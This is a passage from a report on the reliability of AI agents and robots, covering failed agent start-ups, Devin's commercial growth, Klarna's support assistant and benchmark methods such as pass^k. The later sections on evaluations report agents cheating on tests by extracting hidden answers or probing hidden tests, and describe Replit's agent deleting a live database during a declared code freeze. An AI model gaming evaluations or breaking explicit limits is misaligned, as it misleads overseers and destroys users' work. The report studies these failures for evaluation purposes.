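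In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company said its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly. It was also under pressure to cut costs, which gave it a reason to present a reorganisation as progress, but outside results support the technical claim. He and colleagues cite a system in which GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the 2026 household jobs, with one attempt at each.

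### Is the remaining problem in the models or the hardware?

People who expect better models to close the gap can point to rapid recent gains. The best published full-task result in the BEHAVIOR contest more than tripled in a year, on a wider range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra performed nearly as well as specialised systems when given notes prepared from demonstrations. OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 partly because it had too little robot data, the same shortage that Brondmo described. If a general model has already learned much of the necessary knowledge from text, images and video, a robot company may need far less data of its own. Learned controllers can already be very reliable in narrow tasks. The winner of another 2026 contest succeeded in 99.3% of simulated runs, with 1,000 new starting conditions for each task (Larchenko, 2026, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*).

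Still, a system that completes 45% of household jobs is far short of 90% reliability. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that GPT-6 Astra remains limited in precise and fast movements, and its 37% result took over 400 minutes of computing per task, though some of that was one-off preparation. A better model also doesn't make an actuator last longer or lower the price of an Atlas. Xu points out that humanoid makers can't yet buy standard actuators good enough for walking, so each team designs its own.

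Atlas's low output fits either view, since Boston Dynamics would have little reason to build thousands of robots before the software was ready.

Teleoperation can help separate hardware problems from software problems. If a skilled operator can do a job by controlling the robot remotely and the software can't, the robot's body is good enough and the software is at fault. People completed 20,000 demonstrations this way in the BEHAVIOR simulation (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026), so software is the main limit there, though simulated robots don't wear out. Vicarious is the opposite case, since it had an experienced surgeon at the controls and still couldn't finish its machine.

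Making the comparison on real humanoids would require a long record of teleoperated work, with each failure sorted by cause. AgiBot may be well placed to produce one because, according to Stanford HAI, it runs about 100 teleoperated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day to collect training data.

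## Why did AI-agent companies close or change course?

Between 2024 and 2026, some AI-agent companies got into trouble because their products often failed at the tasks in their launch demos. Others still had paying customers when they closed, after larger companies had begun to offer much the same thing. Agent software costs almost nothing to distribute, and rivals can usually copy the idea almost as cheaply.

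### Two gadgets that did less than their makers showed

Humane, a San Francisco start-up, made the AI Pin, a $699 badge that answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It also required a $24 monthly subscription. In Humane's November 2023 launch video, the Pin named the wrong places to watch the next solar eclipse and overstated the protein in a handful of almonds. Attentive viewers could spot these errors months before anyone received a Pin.

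The first Pins shipped in April 2024. David Pierce, who reviewed the device for The Verge, had three or four failed interactions for every successful one, a success rate of 20% to 25%. Most failures wasted only a moment of the wearer's time, but a phone could do the same things and worked nearly every time. The Verge later reported, based on internal sales data, that customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August. In June, Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery could catch fire.

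Fortune's *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (2025) reported that Humane closed in February 2025 and sold most of its assets to HP. HP gave the price as $116 million, though Fortune printed $166 million. InternetUA's *Кладовище ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian survey of failed AI projects, says investors had put in $230 million. It attributes the failure to performance problems and the fire risk. Humane switched off the Pin's servers ten days after announcing the sale, which disabled most of the device's functions.

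The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld assistant, got similar reviews. Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, presented it in January 2024 with a "large action model" that was supposed to operate apps as a person would. When it shipped that spring, it worked with four outside services, including Uber and Spotify. According to InternetUA, reviewers panned it as unfinished and unstable. Rabbit kept updating it, and in November 2024 released a test version of a feature that let owners teach the device new tasks, an idea Lyu had shown ten months earlier.

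Both gadgets got poor reviews because they were unreliable, so unreliability alone can't explain why only Humane closed. The R1 cost less than a third as much as Humane's gadget and had no subscription, so a disappointed owner had less reason to return it. Humane had also raised so much money that its investors would not have been satisfied with a small business selling an imperfect gadget.

### Adept and the cost of better models

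Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in 2022. That September, two months before ChatGPT came out, the company showed a model called ACT-1 working in a web browser. A user typed a request, and the model clicked and typed in a property site or a sales database. Adept raised about $415 million. In June 2024, its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues moved to Amazon, which licensed Adept's technology.

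Adept said in its announcement that if it carried on, raising money to train models would take much of its attention away from building the agent. It gave no failure rate for the agent. The financial reason is believable, because Adept trained its own models and was competing with far richer laboratories. But an agent that already did office work dependably could have earned some of that money, so reliability was probably part of the funding problem.

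Individual steps still needed work two and a half years after the ACT-1 demo. In March 2025, Luan's group at Amazon released his next product, Nova Act, a tool for building browser agents. Amazon advertised scores above 90% on awkward single steps, such as choosing a date or using a drop-down menu. By the earlier 20-step formula, an agent that completed each step 90% of the time would finish only 12% of its tasks.

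### Devin's launch and the 20-task trial

Cognition (2026) dates its founding to January 2024. Two months later it introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Devin plans the work, writes the code, runs it and submits a proposed change. Critics disputed one of the launch videos. Cognition itself reported that Devin, working without help, fixed 13.86% of a sample of real software faults from the SWE-bench test. The previous best was 1.96%, so this was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six of every seven faults.

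Answer.AI, a small research laboratory, tried Devin on its own work for a month and published the results in January 2025 as *Thoughts on a Month with Devin*. Of 20 tasks, three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Devin did well at copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. But it spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this, and invented features that didn't exist. On other tasks it produced code too complicated to use.

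The testers were more troubled that they couldn't predict which tasks would work. Tasks that resembled the early successes failed too. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency.

Three successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 38%. Even the top of that range is less than half the 79% at which reviewed machine work paid for itself in the earlier example. At a 15% success rate, the $20 task in that example would cost about $64. *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, likewise reports that early users found the results hard to control and that reviewing them could raise costs. Devin's price of $500 a month put off many others.

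The trial's 15% is close to the 13.86% in Cognition's launch material. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Cognition had updated Devin in between. But a buyer who relied on the published figure instead of the videos would have had about the right expectation.

### How Devin became a business

Cognition said in a late-2025 performance review of Devin that customers had merged 67% of its proposed changes into their main codebase, up from 34% a year earlier. Neither figure is directly comparable to Answer.AI's 15%, because a customer may merge a change after several corrections. Customers had also had time to learn which jobs to give Devin, so the increase reflects how they chose jobs as well as improvements in the models.

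Revenue then grew very quickly. The table combines figures from Huxiu, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and the company's December funding announcement (Cognition, 2026). The revenue figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

| 2026 | Revenue run rate | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May | $492 million | $26 billion |
| September | almost $900 million | $48 billion |
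| December | over $1.4 billion | $78 billion |

Some of this revenue comes from Windsurf, a code editor in which the programmer stays in control, so it isn't all evidence about Devin. Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf in 2025, and Huxiu reports that the purchase brought more than 350 business customers and more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue. The number of Devin's changes merged each day is better evidence. According to Cognition, it rose 95% between September and December 2026, but it doesn't show how many changes customers rejected or how many merged changes later caused faults.

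Devin succeeded commercially without meeting the definition of dependable autonomy. If customers rejected a third of its changes in 2025, someone had to review them all. Software development suits human review unusually well, because automatic tests catch many errors and a rejected change wastes some review time but harms nobody. Cognition could also build on other companies' models, so Devin improved when those models did, while Adept had to pay to train its own.

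Cognition scaled back its claims for Devin, then expanded them again. Huxiu reports that by May 2026 Cognition was presenting Devin as a way to get through chores that programmers dislike, and no longer as a replacement for programmers. In December it described agents that look after a whole area of a company's software and turn "every bug report into a shipped fix", but it published no failure rate for that work.

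The Answer.AI trial gave readers in January 2025 reasonable grounds not to buy Devin, but not to predict that Cognition, Devin's maker, would fail. Cognition passed $1 billion in annualised revenue 20 months later. The trial tested one version of an agent whose underlying models were improving fast, and Cognition had enough money to wait for them to improve.

### Operator and Relay

Those same improvements hurt companies whose product was a feature that a larger firm could add. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, in January 2025, then moved its abilities into ChatGPT until the separate product had no purpose, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються. Які продукти не змогли втриматися на ринку* (2026). Operator's discontinuation is therefore poor evidence that browser agents failed. A start-up selling a similar agent then had to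 persuade people to pay separately for something close to what ChatGPT already included.

Relay, founded in 2021, let businesses connect their apps and hand routine work such as invoices, onboarding and meeting briefs to AI agents, with a person approving anything important. It told customers on 16 July 2026 that it was closing. Its founder, Jacob Bank, took a senior job on Google's Chrome browser and brought some of the staff with him, according to the Ghanaian Times article *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google’s Chrome team* (2026).

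Inbox Zero's *Relay.app Is Shutting Down* (2026), a guide by a rival, lists the deadlines, refunds and exports covered in the closure notice. The guide gives no reason for the closure and no reliability figure. The Stack's *Relay shuts up shop as CEO heads to AI-ify Chrome* (2026) quotes the public statement by Bank, Relay's CEO, which was about the new job.

In the launch post on Product Hunt's *Relay.app Agents* page, Bank had written that the agents handled 26,323 webinar sign-ups, dealt with 2,253 customers' support requests and prepared briefs for 1,014 meetings. These totals describe repeated work in a real business, but Bank did not report in the post how many of the briefs were wrong or how often he had to step in. If 5% of the briefs had contained a serious mistake, about 50 would have been bad, and the advertised total would have been the same.

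Outsiders have offered two explanations for what happened to Relay. InternetUA, summarising TechCrunch, says that OpenAI and Google built similar features into their own products. Nico, in *Another Agent Down*, points instead to the economics. Relay had nine employees, about 1,000 paying customers and more than 200 app connections to maintain. A typical business customer paid $100 to $200 a month. If every customer paid that much, Relay took in about $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, which had to cover salaries and the cost of running the models.

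Relay's reliability problems may have shown up as maintenance work. A customer's workflow could break whenever an outside company changed its software, and Relay had more than 20 connections to maintain per employee, on average. Nico doesn't say how often workflows broke, so how much this contributed to the closure is a guess. Bank could have kept a modest business going and may simply have preferred the job at Google.

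### Ollie and Anything

Ollie was an assistant for families that handled schedules, meals and payments by text message. Ramesh (2026) reported its seed funding on 8 September 2026 in *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding*. Ollie set its closure for 6 November, 59 days later. Chen (2026), in *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*, reported that chief executive Bill Lennon said the company couldn't grow fast enough to raise more money and named two competitors, Muse and Instinct.

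Lennon's reported explanation doesn't address how well Ollie worked. Growth and reliability are hard to separate in such a product, because a parent who misses a dentist's appointment because the assistant made a mistake may stop using it and tell other parents. No outsider published a test of Ollie against its rivals, so we can't tell from the record whether families left because of mistakes or never heard of it.

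The startup Anything let people without programming skills describe an app and have AI build and host it. It raised $11 million at a $100 million valuation and spent $2 million on its web address. Within two weeks of launch, it reported an annual run rate of $2 million, which amounts to only about $77,000 over two weeks. Apple removed its iPhone app twice in 2026, and an agent platform it launched in August was closing by early December. This account comes from Chen (2026), *Anything Shuts Down AI App Builder After $100M Valuation*.

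On 6 December 2026, Anything emailed its users that it had made "the hard decision" to go in a new direction and would stop being an app builder. CFi.CN's *1亿估值AI建App平台一年后急转弯 Anything宣布关停* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and that its founders and main investors did not respond to questions. Hosted apps will go offline on 4 January, according to GeekRadar's *Anything is closing its app builder. Hosted apps go offline January 4* (2026). For a small business that takes bookings through one of those apps, the closure is a reliability failure even if the software had run well until then.

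In *Anything is shutting down. Here’s how i got out first*, Koetsier (2026), a customer, describes using Anything to build a directory of humanoid robots. The site looked finished in a browser, with about 22,000 characters of text on its home page, but the raw page that search engines received contained no text. A Google search found none of the site's pages. Koetsier discovered this only after asking why so few visitors came from searches. Later, Anything's connections to other software began to fail, and a 24-hour outage followed.

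Koetsier moved the site elsewhere in a few days using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and cut the monthly bill from more than $200 to about $55. The move involved two faulty database exports and some debugging, but Koetsier estimated that a year earlier it would have taken one or more hired developers several weeks. Better coding models had made app builders like Anything possible, and now they also made it easy for customers to leave. One customer's outage can't explain the closure, but it shows that customers may have had trouble even if a closing notice doesn't mention reliability.

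### Two founders' accounts from smaller companies

Murmur Labs and Olympia were much smaller, and both left detailed first-hand postmortems.

Chase Adams, founding engineer and later technical co-founder of Murmur Labs, describes five years of changing products in *I Spent 5 Years Building Murmur Labs. Here's What Killed It*. One product, Supermanage, used AI to read a team's Slack messages and brief managers before meetings with staff. Managers liked it, but their directors and HR departments controlled the budget, so it didn't sell.

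The company then turned an internal tool into a product called Plumb, which let users connect AI models and other software into a workflow by arranging boxes on a screen. In 2023 or later, it added a mode meant to build the workflow from a written description. The models could not reliably produce a valid workflow in one or two attempts, and the team kept trying to perfect the feature. Adams now thinks "70% magic" (not a measured success rate) would have been enough. That argument is reasonable because users could see the draft on the screen and correct it before running anything.

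Plumb also struggled to find customers. Engineers preferred to write code. Real-estate agents used the workflows repeatedly, but none paid, and serving them properly would have required connections to specialised property databases. Creators, who were supposed to publish workflows for subscribers, did not trust AI to match their taste. The creators' objection is about reliability, but ordinary tests would not measure it, because output with no errors could still fail to match its author's taste.

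In 2023, when the team was deciding whether to build Supermanage, its board thought a competitor might build it first. The board also thought there was plenty of cash, so money was not the immediate problem. The founders announced the closure in October 2025. Adams says OpenAI's Agent Builder, which also uses workflows, proved the basic idea right. It also shows how limited Plumb's opportunity was. Plumb's best feature didn't work while the models were too weak, and once they were strong enough, OpenAI could offer that kind of product itself.

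Olympia sold a small team of AI consultants, such as a strategist and a copywriter, that remembered past work and could send emails. Its technical founder, writing on HackerNoon, reports that monthly revenue fell from a peak of about $7,400 in May 2024 to about $1,900 by mid-2025. The founder blames large AI companies for offering build-your-own assistants and improving their models until Olympia's special features were ordinary. OpenAI opened its custom assistants to free users the month Olympia's revenue peaked, which fits this explanation.

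But platforms did not cause all of Olympia's problems. Its early advertising failed, its message was too broad, and the founders had no written agreement on who decided what. A buyer offered $1 for the remaining assets but withdrew when the legal checks looked likely to cost $50,000. The founders then had a dispute that led directly to the closure.

Both companies kept records that could have shown how often their agents failed. Plumb, for example, logged the steps and errors of every workflow it ran. Neither postmortem gives a failure rate, but the HackerNoon article advises founders to make memory, logging and data export "boring and dependable" from the start. The founders tracked sign-ups, retention and revenue, which showed that customers were leaving but gave little indication of why.

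### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used an agent rather than selling one. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

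By those figures, each of the 700 hypothetical workers would have handled about 156 chats per working day. A person handling one chat at a time, at 11 minutes each, would finish about 44. Either Klarna's staff usually handled three or four chats at once, or the assistant received simpler questions than average. If its questions were simpler, the comparison of times and satisfaction made the assistant look better than it was.

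In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, resulting in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting remote workers for flexible shifts so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as an admission that the AI agent had failed.

Klarna kept its assistant for routine conversations and added people for the ones it handled badly. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million. Average satisfaction could have been the same for the assistant and human agents all along, even if the assistant gave much worse help to a minority of customers with complicated problems. Klarna did not publish results by type of problem, which would have shown whether this happened.

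Klarna's change of course is evidence against replacing all staff with an AI agent, and in favour of using an agent that passes the work it can't do to people. It is also a reason to be cautious about a company's first month of results, since the chief executive's judgement of quality changed within 15 months.

### How the causes shifted between 2024 and 2026

Reliability was a major factor in the early cases, from the AI Pin to Devin. By 2026, the main explanations were competition and money. Three app builders, Anything, Mocha and Rocket, were closing in the same weeks, according to PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026). Rocket's planned funding round had fallen through.

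In *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 象先志 (2026) argues that people often still wanted what a closed app did but no longer had a reason to pay for it separately. For example, a company could charge for an AI assistant that searched the web and summarised the results when general chatbots couldn't search online, but by February 2025 ChatGPT did this for everyone. 象先志 also notes that worldwide downloads of generative-AI apps doubled in 2025, so these apps closed in a growing market.

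Part of the apparent shift may reflect which products were tested. Professional reviewers tested the Pin and the R1, and Answer.AI tested Devin, but nobody published a comparable test of Relay or Ollie, so their failure rates are unknown and may not be low. A founder who could truthfully blame either a rich competitor or a faulty product also has an obvious reason to mention the competitor first.

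Still, the shift is probably real. Relay had about 1,000 customers paying for agents to do repeated office work, and Koetsier could hand much of a website's migration to a coding agent. Neither would have been likely with the agents of early 2024. Investors also had not turned against the whole field, as they had when Starsky closed. Cognition announced more than $3 billion of new funding on 3 December 2026, three days before Anything told its users to find another host.

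## What do tests of autonomous systems miss?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Makers of software agents usually run each task once, in a single wording and with every tool working, and publish the share that passed. That figure is better evidence than a demo video because it includes the failures. But a company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended also needs to know whether the agent would pass again, and whether a pass meant it had done the job.

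### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Two formulas describe repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent run, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent with a 70% success rate has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%, so its maker could truthfully publish either number. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) reports the same two figures as a result of "empirical testing", but they match the formulas so closely that they look more like a worked example.

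Pass@k is a reasonable measure when something can pick out the correct attempt, as a proof checker can. But an agent that refunds customers gets only one attempt at each request, and its owner needs it to succeed every time.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under a company's rules. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites the result that agents completing 60% of tasks on a single run may complete only 25% consistently. The original experiment used eight runs. If every run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of tasks, so it must have handled some of them almost every time.

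The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how unpredictable an agent is. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 70% on both, for any *k*.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. The best score for consistent outcomes is 0.87, where 1 means an agent always gets the same result on the same task. The agent with this score completes 79% of tasks on average. An agent would score about 0.87 if all five of its runs agreed on 80% of tasks and split four to one on the others. If the top agent's runs followed that pattern, and every split was four successes and one failure, it would succeed every time on 63% of tasks and at least once on 83%. The tracker includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

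### Other wordings, broken tools and misplaced confidence

Rabanser and colleagues released the first version of their study in February 2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, steps and costs across runs of the same task | Five runs of each task |
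| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy | Reworded requests, reformatted data and failing tools |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual results | The agent rated its own answer from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm that could do | Another model read the record of each run |

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team ran them on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web and work with files. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

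Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability also depends on the kind of work. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model scores 0.84 for consistency on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other.

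The scoring scale somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The least accurate agent still scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because an agent that fails at a task every time counts as consistent. That score is 0.31 short of perfect, 2.4 times the most reliable agent's shortfall of 0.13. The least accurate agent's failure rate on the tasks is 3.3 times the most reliable agent's, so reliability still lags when shortfalls are compared.

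Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their usual accuracy when the team injected faults into a fifth of tool calls. But the faults were mild because, according to the published pseudocode, the software that injected them also retried each failed call up to three times. The retries had a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls stayed broken. Agents lost more accuracy when the team rewrote tasks with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users type, keeping between 76% and 96%.

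The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had failed. The team took pairs of tasks, one that an agent had completed and one that it had failed, and checked whether the agent had been more confident about the completed one. Guessing would be right for half the pairs. The best agent on this test was right for 75%, but the agent that was most accurate on the tasks themselves was right for only 54%. Its confidence would be little help to a company that wanted to save money by reviewing only the uncertain cases.

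Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking a flight or processing a return. With plain requests, Gemini succeeded 96.9% of the time. When Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, its success rate fell to 88.1%, which means its failure rate nearly quadrupled. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since a request that changes halfway through is more work for a person too. Injected tool faults lowered the success rate by between 7.5% and 10%, depending on how Gupta had built the agent.

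### Passing a test without doing the job

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real fault from a public software project and checks the fix with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. A buyer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a few points.

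Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The agents were more accurate on those 26 and seemed less overconfident, since some of their confident, correct answers had been marked wrong on the full set.

A test can also underestimate a model by giving it poor supporting software. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. After the team switched to software built on Claude Code and corrected some grading errors by hand, the model's score rose so much that the team declared the benchmark solved.

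Even a sound automatic test checks only whether code works, but a project's maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or change. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

Cognition, which makes Devin, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to measure this difference. It grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cognition has a commercial interest in how people grade coding agents, but a benchmark on which the leading model scores below 50% hardly helps sell its own product.

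Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes pass tests by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

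Rabanser and colleagues found that their agents had three routes to the answers for the GAIA benchmark. A file within an agent's reach contained the correct answer, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many runs, an agent went straight to one of the online copies. Anyone looking only at the scores would have counted those runs as successes. The team closed all three routes for the final version.

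Gray Swan, a security company, reported how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Cheating matters outside tests too, because the result can look like finished work. In the earlier cost example, unattended use was the cheapest option only if fewer than about 1.2% of runs failed. If every instance of cheating counted as a failure, only GPT-6.2 Astra would be below that limit, even before counting honest mistakes. But the cheating rate in 25 selected scenarios may not match the rate in ordinary work.

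### Tasks an agent can do half the time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model has a 50% or 80% chance of success. This "time horizon" isn't how long the agent works, since an agent is often several times faster than a person.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Its success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. Of those that took a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

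METR publishes no 99% horizon because one would be hard to measure. METR models an agent's chance of success as *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published figures make *b* about 0.8, which puts its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. To check that, METR would need many very short tasks, which it says are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement, because even a perfect agent could not reach 99% if the scoring wrongly failed more than 1% of correct answers.

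The half-minute figure is doubtful because the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that took people two minutes and tasks that took them 30. A model that succeeds at 80% of 25-minute tasks may therefore do little better on two-minute ones.

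In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon estimates. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures presumably use METR's usual 50% success rate.

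Faisal cites an analysis of the 80% horizon by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated the horizon on the companies' real work at nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were about five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times higher.

| What the estimate covers | 50% success | 80% success |
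|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Leading models on METR's tasks, late 2026 | About a working week | About 5 to 11 hours (extrapolated) |
| Real work at Google, late 2026 | No figure | 9 minutes |
| Real work at OpenAI, late 2026 | No figure | 16 minutes |

The gap between METR's tasks and office work is plausible, since METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI has said its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In its update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none good enough to use. But Naam's figures depend on how each company timed its tasks, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

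METR's estimates have also become less precise as models have become too capable for its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Some recent horizons fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. In the new tests, most of the human completion times are estimates, because measuring them would mean paying people to spend a week or more on each task.

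*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress is therefore better established than the horizons. A forecaster may care mostly about the rate, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a three-hour job today needs to know its horizon.

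METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If a 99% horizon began at half a minute with GPT-5 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours around August 2028, about three years after GPT-5's release. By then the 50% horizon would be more than a year of full-time work.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public test of self-driving cars was a count of disengagements, the times automated driving ended because of a failure or to keep the car safe. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies with testing permits to report this count and their miles driven each year, and journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of the two.

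In the filings for 2019, Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement, compared with 13,200 for Waymo and 12,200 for Cruise. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles, compared with Waymo's 1.45 million, and reported six disengagements. Six events are too few for a precise rate, and Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere between about 8,000 and 49,000 miles per disengagement.

Even with more miles, the ranking would have been unsound. Companies drove on different roads, and safety drivers have fewer reasons to intervene on a quiet suburban street than in central San Francisco. Each company also decided for itself which interventions were necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. An inattentive safety driver, like the one in Uber's Tempe crash, also records few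 disengagements.

The reports also became less useful as companies removed the safety drivers. The state's 2026 rules require companies to report immobilised cars, which are harder to leave out because other people can see them stuck in the road. The newer reports still won't show how often a car meets a particular hazard, which is unknown for the construction zones where Waymo's cars failed.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

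In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Business Insider and Tom's Hardware covered the incident, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two of their metrics could have given a warning. Measuring how much harm an agent's rule-breaking could do might have revealed a tendency to take irreversible actions. Rewording the instructions would have shown whether the agent obeyed a ban on deleting the database however it was phrased.

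Their general benchmarks would probably not have caught it, though. Running the 26 τ-bench tasks five times each gives 130 runs, none of which involves a code freeze. Even if they all did, an agent that deleted a database in one session out of 1,000 would have only a 12% chance of doing so during those runs.

A test designed for this situation would have had a much better chance of catching this failure. Replit could have given the agent a disposable copy of a live database, declared a freeze in several different wordings, and then created a problem that deletion appeared to solve. If the agent broke the freeze in 5% of such sessions, 60 sessions would have had about a 95% chance of revealing it. The tester has to think of the situation in advance, but the possibility that an agent with access to live data would destroy some of it was not obscure in 2025. Replit could also have kept the agent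 away from live data while it was developing software. After the incident, its chief executive said the company would do so.

Developers often build the right test only after the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes an evaluation based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it does anything it isn't authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but it is much weaker evidence about situations where no incident has yet alerted developers to a problem.

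### Are more demanding tests worth the cost?

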